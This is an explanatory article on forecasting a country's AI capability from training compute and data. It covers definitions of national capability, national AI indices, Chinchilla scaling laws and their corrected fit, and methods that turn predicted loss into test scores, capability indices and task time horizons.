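# Forecasting National AI Capability from Compute and Data

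## What goes into a forecast of a country's AI capability?

A forecast of national AI capability estimates what AI systems a country will be able to build, host or use, and by when. Such forecasts can start from the amounts of computing power and data used to train AI models. Both have a fairly regular statistical relation to how well a finished model performs. Researchers have measured that relation on past models, and forecasters extend it to future ones. Forecasting for one country is harder than for the whole world because firms often use chips located in other countries, and because "a country's AI capability" can mean several different things.

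### The basic vocabulary

The models in question are mostly large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, and the number of parameters is the model's size. During training, software feeds the model text and gradually adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. Developers measure the training data in tokens, which are the words or pieces of words that the model takes as input.

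All this adjusting takes a great deal of arithmetic. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for "floating-point operations") used to train one model. A bigger model needs more arithmetic for each token, and that arithmetic is repeated for every token, so training compute rises with both the size of the model and the number of tokens.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. After the words "the capital of Malaysia is Kuala", a good model puts nearly all its probability on "Lumpur", while a poor one spreads it over many words. The less probability a model gives the correct word, the larger the penalty. The loss is the average penalty over a large body of text, so lower is better.

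A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, that estimates a model's loss from its size, its data and its training compute. It is useful as long as new models keep falling near the fitted curve. A developer can train a handful of small models, fit the curve, and estimate the loss of a far larger model before paying to train it.

### From chips to dates

A forecast for a country runs through four steps, and each one feeds the next.

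A forecast begins with a country's chips, data, money and people. Chips limit training compute through their number, their speed, how long they run, and the share of them a developer can use for a single model. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Money buys or rents chips, at home or abroad. The amount of data determines the number of training tokens. People matter mostly because they improve methods, and a better-designed training run reaches the same loss with less compute.

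The scaling law then turns compute and data into an expected loss. But a ministry wants to know whether a model can write software or help a doctor, so the forecaster needs another fitted relation between loss (or compute directly) and performance on tests of ability.

The last step is to estimate dates, which depend on how fast compute grows. Suppose a country's leading developer needs sixteen times its present training compute to reach the level at which foreign models first managed some task. That takes two years if its compute quadruples every year, or four if it doubles every year. The forecast is then two to four years from now, or somewhat sooner if methods also improve. The range comes mainly from uncertainty about the growth rate.

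The first step, counting a country's chips, may be the least reliable. OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* found that no country had sufficient data on its own AI compute. Outside researchers have since filled some of the gap with satellite images and company statements, but errors in the chip count still carry through to the estimates of loss, abilities and dates.

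### Four meanings of "national capability"

Before collecting any numbers, a forecaster has to settle what the forecast is about. "National capability" can refer to:

1. the models that a country's own firms and laboratories develop, wherever the chips happen to be;
2. the models that anyone trains on its soil, whoever owns them;
3. the models that its people can use, whoever built them;
4. the total amount of AI work that the chips in the country can run.

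For the United States these roughly coincide, which is probably why people so often run them together. For Malaysia they come apart completely.

Malaysia is a considerable AI power if capability means the amount of AI work a country's chips can run. *DayOne Nusajaya*, an October 2026 estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centres, puts a single campus in the southern state of Johor at about 584,000 H100-equivalents, up from 34,000 at the end of 2024. By comparison, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) cites the Chinese company DeepSeek's own figure for training its V3 model, released in December 2024: 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, which has about the same arithmetic speed as the H100. The Johor campus could supply that many chip-hours in under five hours, although a real training run would not divide up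 so neatly.

A country can also do well on a count of models trained on its soil when foreign companies train theirs there. TechSpot, relaying the Financial Times, reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, were training their latest language models in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, where they can use Nvidia chips that US export rules keep out of China. The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026) describes one such deal. Fortune explained in April 2025 that distance matters little for training, which is not interactive and can happen anywhere with land and power, whereas online games and stock trading need a data centre close to the user because every millisecond counts.

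However, a finished model can easily be moved out of the country where it was trained, because it is a file of parameters. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build models there and take them home.

Malaysia's AI capability looks very low if measured by the models its own firms have developed. Microsoft's 2025 *AI Diffusion Report* lists the seven countries that had a model among the world's top 200: the United States, China, France, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Canada and Israel.

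The remaining factor is the models people can use, and the United Arab Emirates is a clearer example of its importance than Malaysia. It was not among the seven either, yet by Hwang's account of Microsoft's figures for the first quarter of 2026, 70.1% of its working-age population used generative AI, against 17.8% worldwide. Microsoft estimates these shares from data on the use of its own products, adjusted for market share and internet access. The figures don't measure how good the models are or what people do with them. Still, a forecast of what Emiratis will be able to do with AI in 2028 should depend far more on what American and Chinese companies sell them than on any training run in Abu Dhabi.

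Two practical problems follow. The first is double counting. ByteDance's 36,000 chips belong in China's total if the question is what Chinese firms can develop, and in Malaysia's if it is what runs in Malaysia, but an analyst may mistakenly add them to both. The second is uncertainty about who controls the chips. Epoch AI lists the owner of the Johor campus's chips as unknown. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in another Johor data centre. Mustaffa (2026), in *Sudden chill amid a boom*, reported in late November that new US restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China, and on Chinese firms' remote use of them, may put Malaysian projects that depend on Chinese customers at risk. US decisions can therefore change who uses the capacity Malaysia hosts,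 or whether it is used at all.

Predicting loss from compute, and then dates from loss, works best for the models that a country's firms develop, because a scaling law relates the compute used to train a model to that model's loss. To forecast the total amount of AI work, a forecaster counts chips and can skip loss. A country's use of AI depends more on price, language and access than on domestic compute.

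### National rankings

Someone looking up how a country is doing in AI will probably find a ranking before a forecast. A ranking combines many indicators into one score per country. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contains an early and unusually transparent example, the AI Potential Index. Ding identified four drivers of AI development, measured each with one or more proxies expressed as a percentage of the world total, and averaged the four drivers with equal weight.

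| Driver | What stood in for it | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Share of semiconductor production; funding for makers of one type of chip | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research and algorithms | Number of AI experts; presentations at a leading conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial sector | AI companies; investment in them; start-up funding | 25.9 | 41.1 |
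| Index | Average of the four | 17 | 33 |

China came out with about half the American score. Ding called the index a first cut and used it sensibly, to test an argument. A senior executive at Baidu, the Chinese search company, had claimed that data was the ultimate driver and that China's lead in it would outweigh its weaknesses elsewhere. How much would data have to matter for that to be true? Ding's answer was over four times as much as each of the other drivers, and solving the sum with the figures in the table gives about 5.2. (Whether a large population supplies better training data at all is a separate argument.)

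The same table shows how much the index can depend on a single input. The commercial score includes China's share of world funding for AI start-ups in 2017, which was 48%. Ding reports that the share was 11.3% a year earlier. Using that figure would lower China's index from 17 to 14, with every other entry unchanged. The hardware row covers who makes chips and who funds chipmakers, but not how many AI chips a country has running, which is the first number needed for a compute-based forecast.

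Ding later shifted focus from the models a country develops to the models it uses. *China's AI Implementation Gap* argues that debates about China focus too much on its capacity to innovate and too little on how widely it adopts what already exists.

The think tank Brookings reached the opposite conclusion about which country was ahead. Its report *How countries are leveraging computing power* used ten indicators, including supercomputers, investment, patents and papers. Its analysts converted each indicator into a country rank and grouped most of them into two factors. The United States and China both stood at the 94th percentile for technology and research, while the United States led on investment, at the 96th percentile to China's 91st. Brookings nevertheless judged China to be "in far better shape", because it had both the population to supply skilled people and the money to supply technology.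 Its conclusion therefore depended on a judgement about people, since the United States was slightly ahead in the technology data. *The Global Landscape of AI Power*, a summary on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, later restated the result as the claim that China "will dominate AI".

Ranks also don't show how far apart countries are. The ranks are the same whether the first country has ten times as much of something as the second or one per cent more.

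Current indices are more elaborate. In *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) at Stanford combined 42 indicators for 36 countries, scaling each from 0 for the lowest country to 100 for the highest. Four senior members of the team each proposed weights, and the median became the default, which users can change. The team filled in missing figures with the median of all countries. The indicators include notable models, private investment and mentions of AI in legislative proceedings, so more parliamentary discussion of AI raises a country's score. The tool measures computing power using the Top500 list of supercomputers, so a commercial campus like the one in Johor counts only if it appears there. Prabhakar and colleagues warn against using one kind of computing facility to stand in for another, because a national supercomputer, a private training cluster and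 a commercial cloud region give different people access to different things.

A state institute, the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, publishes China's own index. The latest edition, published in July 2026, covers 46 countries with 41 indicators. The United States scored 78.44 and China 60.49 (Liu [刘], 2026, *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布*).

The two indices disagree about whether the American lead is growing or shrinking. On the Chinese institute's figures, it shrank from 22.02 points in 2023 to 19.96 in 2024. Stanford's gap grew from about 30 points for 2023 to nearly 42 in the next edition, according to the scores listed in Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub*. That edition uses data through 2024 (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025, *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025*). The Stanford team revised its indicators between the two editions,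 so some of the increase may be an artefact. The United Kingdom's score fell by more than a third, from 27.21, which put it in third place, to below South Korea's 17.24. That fall is probably due more to the revision than to changes in Britain.

It is hard to say what would make one set of weights better than another. Stanford HAI, the institute behind the Vibrancy Tool, reports that the United States produces more of the top models while China leads in publications, citations, patent output and industrial robots. Whoever sets the weights therefore largely decides how close the race looks, and no later event can prove the choice wrong. A scaling law also contains weights of a sort, but researchers fit them to the measured losses of real models, and if the next model misses the predicted loss, they can measure how far off the law was.

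A relative score also can't predict when a country will reach a given capability. Suppose China has half of America's private investment in AI and the lowest country has almost none. China scores about 50 on that indicator. If both countries double their investment, China still scores about 50, although both can now train much larger models. If only the United States doubles its investment, China's score falls to about 25 even though its own investment hasn't changed. Ding suggested projecting the AI Potential Index forward from past scores, which could produce a figure for China's share in, say, 2030, but would not show what a country with that share could do.

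A forecast has to be specific enough to check. One example is that the best model from a South Korean firm will match the current American leader on a named set of tests between March and November 2027, which anyone could verify by December 2027. Measurements of how far a country's models lag already exist, and they are in months rather than test points. In 2025 Microsoft put Israel, the last of the seven countries it ranked, 11 months behind the frontier, meaning the most capable models in the world at that date. Prabhakar and colleagues cite independent assessments that placed leading Chinese models three to eight months behind the strongest closed American ones in mid-2026.

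## How do scaling laws predict a model's loss from compute and data?

Most scaling laws in use today descend from two papers that gave conflicting advice on how to allocate compute. In the earlier paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss follows a power law, meaning that multiplying an input by a fixed factor always divides the loss by another fixed factor. For instance, doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95 as long as data and compute were plentiful.

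"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" concluded that a developer with more compute should spend most of it on a bigger model. With ten times the compute, the model should be about 5.5 times larger but trained on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers roughly followed this recommendation. DeepMind's Gopher, for example, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, or about one token per parameter.

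In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models and concluded that model size and training tokens should grow in equal proportion, so with ten times the compute, each should be about 3.2 times as large. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, with roughly the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests and scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, over seven points higher than Gopher. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the standard rule of thumb.

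Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference between their answer and that of Kaplan's team to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step adjusts the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for every run, so the short runs ended before the learning rate had fallen much.

That explanation turned out to be mostly wrong. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) first reproduced the older result, in which the best model size grew as C^0.84 on one dataset, where C is training compute. They then removed the differences from Chinchilla one at a time. Counting the arithmetic in the model's last layer, which Kaplan's team had left out, lowered the exponent to 0.71. Shortening the warm-up phase at the start of training, which was too long for small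 models, lowered it to 0.60. Fixing the learning-rate schedule lowered it only to 0.57. Tuning the training settings separately for each model size lowered it to 0.50, Chinchilla's figure, even with a constant learning rate.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced much of the gap to a related cause. Kaplan's team had left embeddings (the parameters that turn tokens into numbers) out of its parameter count. Embeddings make up a large share of a small model's parameters but a negligible share of a large one's. Both explanations involve errors that are large in small models and shrink as models grow. Any scaling law can have such errors, because researchers fit it mostly to small models.

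### The formula

The Chinchilla law gives a model's final loss L as the sum of three terms:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are constants that researchers estimate from training runs.

- E is the floor. After "she ordered a glass of", several words are reasonable, and no model can know which one the writer chose.
- A/N^α is the loss that comes from the model being too small to represent all the patterns in the text. With α at about 0.35, doubling the model's size shrinks this term by about a fifth.
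- B/D^β is the loss that comes from training on too little text. It shrinks in the same way as tokens are added.

The second and third terms together are the reducible loss. Kaplan's team fitted power laws with no irreducible term, which makes a large difference at high compute.

Kaplan and colleagues approximate training compute as C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of six. For Chinchilla, that comes to 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10^23 operations.

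### The best split of a compute budget

With C fixed, a bigger model means fewer tokens, since D = C/(6N). Substituting this into the formula leaves N as the only choice:

L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

As N grows, the second term falls and the third rises. The loss is lowest where the two changes cancel. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

If the exponents are about equal, then, the best split is the one where the model's size and the amount of data contribute about equally to the reducible loss. Solving for N and D gives the compute-optimal values:

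N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). When α equals β, both exponents are one half, and size and tokens grow in step, as Hoffmann's team recommended.

The loss follows from the same condition. At the best split the data term is always α/β times the size term, so the reducible loss is (1 + α/β) × A/N^α. Putting in the compute-optimal N, which grows as C^(β/(α+β)), gives

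L − E = constant × C^(−αβ/(α+β))

This last formula is the useful one for a forecast, because it needs only a compute figure.

### Fitting the constants, and a mistake in the original fit

Researchers train many small models of different sizes on different numbers of tokens, record the final losses, and use a program to find the five constants that make the formula fit those losses best. Hoffmann and colleagues measured each error as a difference in logarithms, so that a 1% error counts the same at any level of loss. Their penalty, the Huber loss, grows with the square of a small error but only in proportion to a large one, which keeps a few unusual runs from distorting the fit. Because this kind of search can settle on constants that aren't the best available, they started it from a grid of 4,500 different guesses and kept the best result.

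They also estimated the best split in two more direct ways. First, they found the lowest loss that any run had reached at each level of compute. Second, they trained models of different sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets and saw which size did best. The best model size grew as C^0.50 by the first method and C^0.49 by the second, compared with C^0.46 by the fitted formula.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) showed in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the formula's constants were wrong. Working at Epoch AI without the original data, they recovered 240 of the runs from a published scatter plot, reading each run's loss from the colour of its dot, and fitted the formula again. Their constants matched the data much better. The original team then confirmed that its program had averaged the prediction errors over all runs instead of summing them, which made the numbers so small that the search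 for the best constants stopped early. The original paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

The original paper gave a suspiciously narrow range for the exponent on model size, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu estimated that a range that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs.

| | Original fit | Refit (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
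| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 (1293.23) |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |
| Loss exponent, αβ/(α+β) | 0.155 | 0.178 |

The original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, which is inconsistent with the 20 that the team used for Chinchilla. For Chinchilla's compute budget, the refit constants give an optimum of 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, close to what the team built. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) later found that the 20-to-1 ratio hardly changed across three ways of counting the original models' parameters, even though the counts differed by up to 15%. The ratio is much less certain for training runs of 10^26 operations or more, where Besiroglu and colleagues could only place it between 4 and 40.

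### A developer with a tenth of the compute

Suppose the frontier developer trains a model with 10^26 operations and a developer in another country has 10^25. Both use the same methods and equally good data, and both split their compute in the best way. With the refit constants, the loss exponent is

0.3478 × 0.3658 / (0.3478 + 0.3658) = 0.178

and 10^0.178 is 1.51. The second developer's reducible loss is about one and a half times the frontier's.

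| | Frontier | A tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^26 | 10^25 |
| Best model size | 1.0 trillion parameters | 0.31 trillion |
| Best number of tokens | 16 trillion | 5.3 trillion |
| Reducible loss | 0.063 | 0.095 |
| Total loss | 1.880 | 1.912 |

The total loss rises by only 1.7%, because the floor makes up nearly all of it. The frontier model assigns the correct next token a probability of 15.3% on (geometric) average, and the smaller model assigns it 14.8%. A perfect model would assign it 16.2%. Whether the half-percentage-point difference matters depends on how it affects what a model can do, which the scaling law doesn't predict.

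Kaplan's formula would have given a very different answer, because loss in it falls as C^−0.05 with no floor. A tenth of the compute therefore always raises total loss by about 12%. The refit constants give a similar increase at small scale, 11% when compute drops from 10^21 operations to 10^20, but a smaller one at larger scale, where the floor makes up most of the loss.

The small exponent helps a country that is behind, because a developer with a hundredth of the frontier's compute has only about 2.3 times the frontier's reducible loss. But the same exponent makes progress hard for everyone, since halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute.

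The absolute figures in the table are less reliable than the factor of 1.5. A run of 10^26 operations uses more than a thousand times the compute of any run in the fit, and the standard error on E is about half of the frontier model's reducible loss. But an error in E shifts both developers' losses together, so most of the comparison between them still holds.

### Do the constants carry over to other data and methods?

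The constants above describe one company's models from 2022, trained on one mixture of text. Several teams have since fitted the same formula to other training runs. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) used 117 runs on computer code. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, used Dolma-3, a recent public text collection. Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, compared five optimizers, the rules that determine how each training step changes the parameters, including AdamW, the usual choice for years, and the newer Muon and Scion.

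The individual constants vary enormously. B ranges from 58 to over 16,000, and the floor for code is 0.22, since code is far more predictable than prose. (Floors also depend on how the developer cuts text into tokens, so they are hard to compare.) The effect of having a tenth of the compute, worked out from each pair of exponents, varies much less:

| Fit | α | β | Reducible loss with a tenth of the compute |
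|---|---|---|---|
| Original Chinchilla fit | 0.339 | 0.285 | × 1.43 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | × 1.51 |
| *Scaling Laws for Code* | 0.485 | 0.298 | × 1.53 |
| Qin and colleagues | 0.283 | 0.435 | × 1.48 |
| Volkova and colleagues, AdamW | 0.49 | 0.38 | × 1.64 |
| Volkova and colleagues, Muon | 0.40 | 0.27 | × 1.45 |
| Volkova and colleagues, Scion | 0.34 | 0.24 | × 1.38 |

So a forecaster can use a factor of roughly 1.4 to 1.6 without knowing exactly which data or optimizer a developer will choose.

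The separate constants vary partly because the data can't determine each one alone. When Volkova and colleagues left out one run at a time and refitted, A and α moved together, as did B and β. A larger A with a larger α gives nearly the same curve over the range of the experiments. They then used the same exponents for every optimizer and let each optimizer multiply N and D by its own factors, which greatly improved predictions for larger runs. In this version, a better optimizer is equivalent to multiplying training compute by a fixed factor. This is the idea behind effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods.

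There is also a theoretical case for shared exponents. In the position paper *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue that general features of how language models learn fix both α and β at about one third, while data and design affect only the other constants. Reducible loss would then fall as C^(−1/6), so a tenth of the compute would raise it by a factor of 1.47. They found that this scaling fits the Chinchilla runs and two other model families. *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026) reports the same data exponent for seven tuned optimizers.

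Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, found the opposite, that some optimizers give a steeper curve. But their experiments used a simple mathematical stand-in for a language model, so it remains unclear whether the effect holds at scale. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, notes that fitted exponents seem to depend more on the data than on the model's design, which fits poorly with Liu and Gore's account.

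The disagreement is about whether a country's disadvantage grows with scale. If exponents are the same everywhere, weaker methods or data have the same effect as cutting compute by a fixed fraction, which a forecaster can estimate once. If a country's data gives a smaller exponent, its developers fall further behind with every increase in scale. The evidence so far favours shared exponents for differences in method, but it is weaker for differences in data.

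### How far the curve can be extended

Even with good data and no programming error, many different curves can fit the same runs. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to four published sets of training runs in the standard way, then looked for other constants that matched each set at least as well. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in each set, the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. A more thorough search for the best fit narrowed the range, but in a synthetic example two fits within 1% of the optimum still differed by a factor of 75.

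A 14-fold uncertainty in compute is a serious problem for predicting when a country will reach a particular loss. If compute doubles every year, the predicted date is uncertain by nearly four years.

Forecasters can do much better when every run follows one carefully controlled recipe. The Delphi project trained 81 small models and then seven larger ones, the largest with 333 times the compute of any small model. According to *Meta Models* (2026), the project's own forecast missed the large models' losses by only 0.018 on average. A plain Chinchilla fit to the same small runs missed by 0.149. That error is about as large as the effect the law is meant to capture, since under the refit constants a tenfold cut in compute raises the loss by 0.165 at 10^22 operations.

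Part of the trouble may lie in the formula itself. Adding the size and data terms implies that more data helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. At Meta, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that the formula works well when size and data are in balance but is off by several per cent when one is far larger than the other. They raised the sum of the two terms to a fitted power k:

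L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

When k = 1, this formula is the Chinchilla law. Letting k vary cut the typical error by a factor of 1.5 to 3. The constants from one formula don't work in the other, so a forecaster can't add k to the refit and keep its other constants unchanged.

### What the law leaves out

The best split gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but developers often depart from it on purpose because a smaller model is cheaper to run. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that companies therefore train small models on far more text than the rule of thumb suggests. Meta's Llama 3 8B was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter. By the refit constants, its reducible loss is about a third higher than the best split would have given with the same compute, and the best split could have matched its loss with less than a fifth of the compute. The formula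 is also least accurate for models this far from the best split. A forecast that calculates loss from compute alone will predict too low a loss for such models.

The formula also leaves out the quality of the text, because D counts every token the same. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman, 2025) adds a quality score Q between 0 and 1, making the data term B/(D^β × Q^γ). If a tenth of the tokens are corrupted, Q is 0.9. This version predicted losses well in small experiments where the team deliberately added noise to clean text. Real web text is harder to score, and how good it needs to be depends on the compute budget. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that, with a large enough model and enough training, loosely filtered text worked better than strictly filtered text. A small developer may therefore gain more from careful filtering than a large one.

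A model's loss also depends on the text used to measure it. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) found that training data largely determines how a model's loss on one kind of text relates to its loss on another, while the model's size and design have little effect. Two developers with the same loss on their own data may therefore have quite different models. The law also covers only text that the model sees once, as *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) points out, so it needs extra terms for repeated data.

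The scaling law covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It doesn't account for the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and solve problems. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how well models predicted worked solutions to school mathematics problems. The results fit a curve closely for the Delphi models, which had only been through pretraining, and much less closely for families of models with further training.

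These scaling laws also have no term for the compute a model uses when it answers. A model can do better on a problem, with no change to its parameters, by writing out long reasoning or making several attempts. Two countries with equally good pretrained models may therefore get different results because one has more chips to run them on. *High-Dimensional Statistics* lists a law covering both training compute and answering compute among the field's open problems.

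## How is predicted loss turned into a forecast of what AI can do?

In the example above, a developer with a tenth of the frontier's compute got a model that gave the correct next token a probability of 14.8% instead of 15.3%. Those two numbers don't show whether the weaker model can fix a particular bug, because loss averages over every token and a task may depend on only a few of them. Small differences also build up over many steps. Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 90% to 95% raises its chance of finishing a ten-step calculation without an error from 35% to 60%.

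Forecasters convert loss into test scores, place models on a general scale of capability, or estimate the length of the tasks a model can complete.

### From loss to test scores

Meta's 2024 forecast for its largest Llama 3 model is a well-known example of the two-step method. Meta's researchers first used small models to predict, from training compute, the large model's loss on the correct answers to a set of school science questions. They then converted that loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve fitted to the small models and the older Llama 2 family.

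Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, give the usual form of the curve:

accuracy = d + a / (1 + e^(−b × (L₀ − L)))

Here L is the predicted loss and d is the score a model gets by guessing, such as 25% when there are four options. The best possible model scores d + a. L₀ is the loss at which a model scores halfway between d and d + a, and b sets how steep the curve is there.

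Suppose d is 25%, a is 70%, b is 10 and L₀ is 0.9. As the loss falls from 1.2 to 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, accuracy rises from 28% to 44%, 76% and 92%. Each step lowers the loss by 0.2, but the middle step adds twice as many points as either of the others. The same difference in loss between two countries' models can therefore produce a large gap in accuracy on one test and almost none on another.

The curve is hard to fit before any model has reached the steep part. If every small model scores between 25% and 30%, the forecaster can't tell where the steep part begins. Accuracy also doesn't always improve when loss does. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite cases where accuracy stopped rising while loss kept improving, and tests on which larger models did worse than smaller ones.

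Many developers can't afford to train a series of small models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead used the scores of 77 existing models from 21 families on common tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. A family is a set of models of different sizes from one developer, trained in much the same way. A single general measure of ability explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and three measures explained about 97%.

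Within each model family, general ability rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute. The lines differed between families because some developers turn compute into ability more efficiently than others. But the relation between general ability and success on a harder task was the same for every family, so a forecaster can fit it to models from any developer, including those that keep their compute secret. Ruan and colleagues used only models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict GPT-4's performance as an agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks).

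This is convenient for a national forecast. Two or three models of different sizes from a South Korean firm would be enough to fit a rough line for that firm, and models from the rest of the world would supply the second relation.

### One scale for many tests

Most tests are useful for only a few years, because the best models soon score close to 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining many tests into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind it. It uses an S-shaped curve again, with a model's ability in place of its loss:

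expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

Each model has an ability, and each test has a difficulty and a slope. A program looks for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. The original study used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. A forecaster can still compare two models that have no test in common if other models' scores link their tests. The fit uses no release dates or compute figures, so a forecaster can check afterwards how ability relates to either.

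The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, and places every other model relative to those two. What a point is worth on a given test depends on the test's slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two tests of equal difficulty, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles):

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
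|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Points are easier to interpret as time. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. At that rate, one point is about 26 days of frontier progress. The frontier for models without such reasoning rose by 6 points a year. Extending the faster trend puts the frontier at about 170 at the end of 2026, with a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176.

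The same data show roughly how much scores rise with compute. Meta trained its Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters on the same amount of text, so the larger one used ten times the compute. It scores 15 points higher. In the Llama 3.1 family, a model trained with about 51 times the compute of another scores 13.6 points higher, or 8 points for each tenfold increase. At 14 points a year, a developer with a tenth of the frontier's compute and equally good methods would be 7 to 13 months behind. This range is only a first estimate because the models are old and their scores have wide error margins (the 90% interval for the smaller Llama 2 model runs from 89 to 105).

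A single number also hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding test, and worse on a test involving images, than their overall ability predicted. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its field. It also warns that developers who optimise for particular tests may get scores that are too high. A country that had built an excellent medical model and little else would look weak on this scale.

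### From compute to the length of tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. A ministry can understand "tasks that take a programmer three hours" more easily than a score of 150 on the ECI. The two measures are closely related, and when Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of about five points corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon.

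Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, connect time horizon to compute directly. They start by assuming that the horizon Y depends only on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

C is training compute and A is the multiplier from better methods. F can be any smooth function. It follows that

growth rate of Y = γ × (growth rate of C + growth rate of A)

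where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%.

Their other main assumption is that better methods come from experiments, and that experiments need chips. If E is the compute spent on experiments, then

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−p) × E^q

The exponent q measures how much extra progress comes from extra chips, and p measures how much harder new ideas are to find as methods improve. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^q / A^p. When E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at q/p times that of E, which keeps this ratio constant. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that the growth rate of A gets halfway to this level within months.

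If training compute and experimental compute both grow at the same rate g, the result is

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + q/p) × g

Both the horizon and compute grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, which implies that γ was constant too. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of the horizon, so its doubling time would rise from seven months to fourteen.

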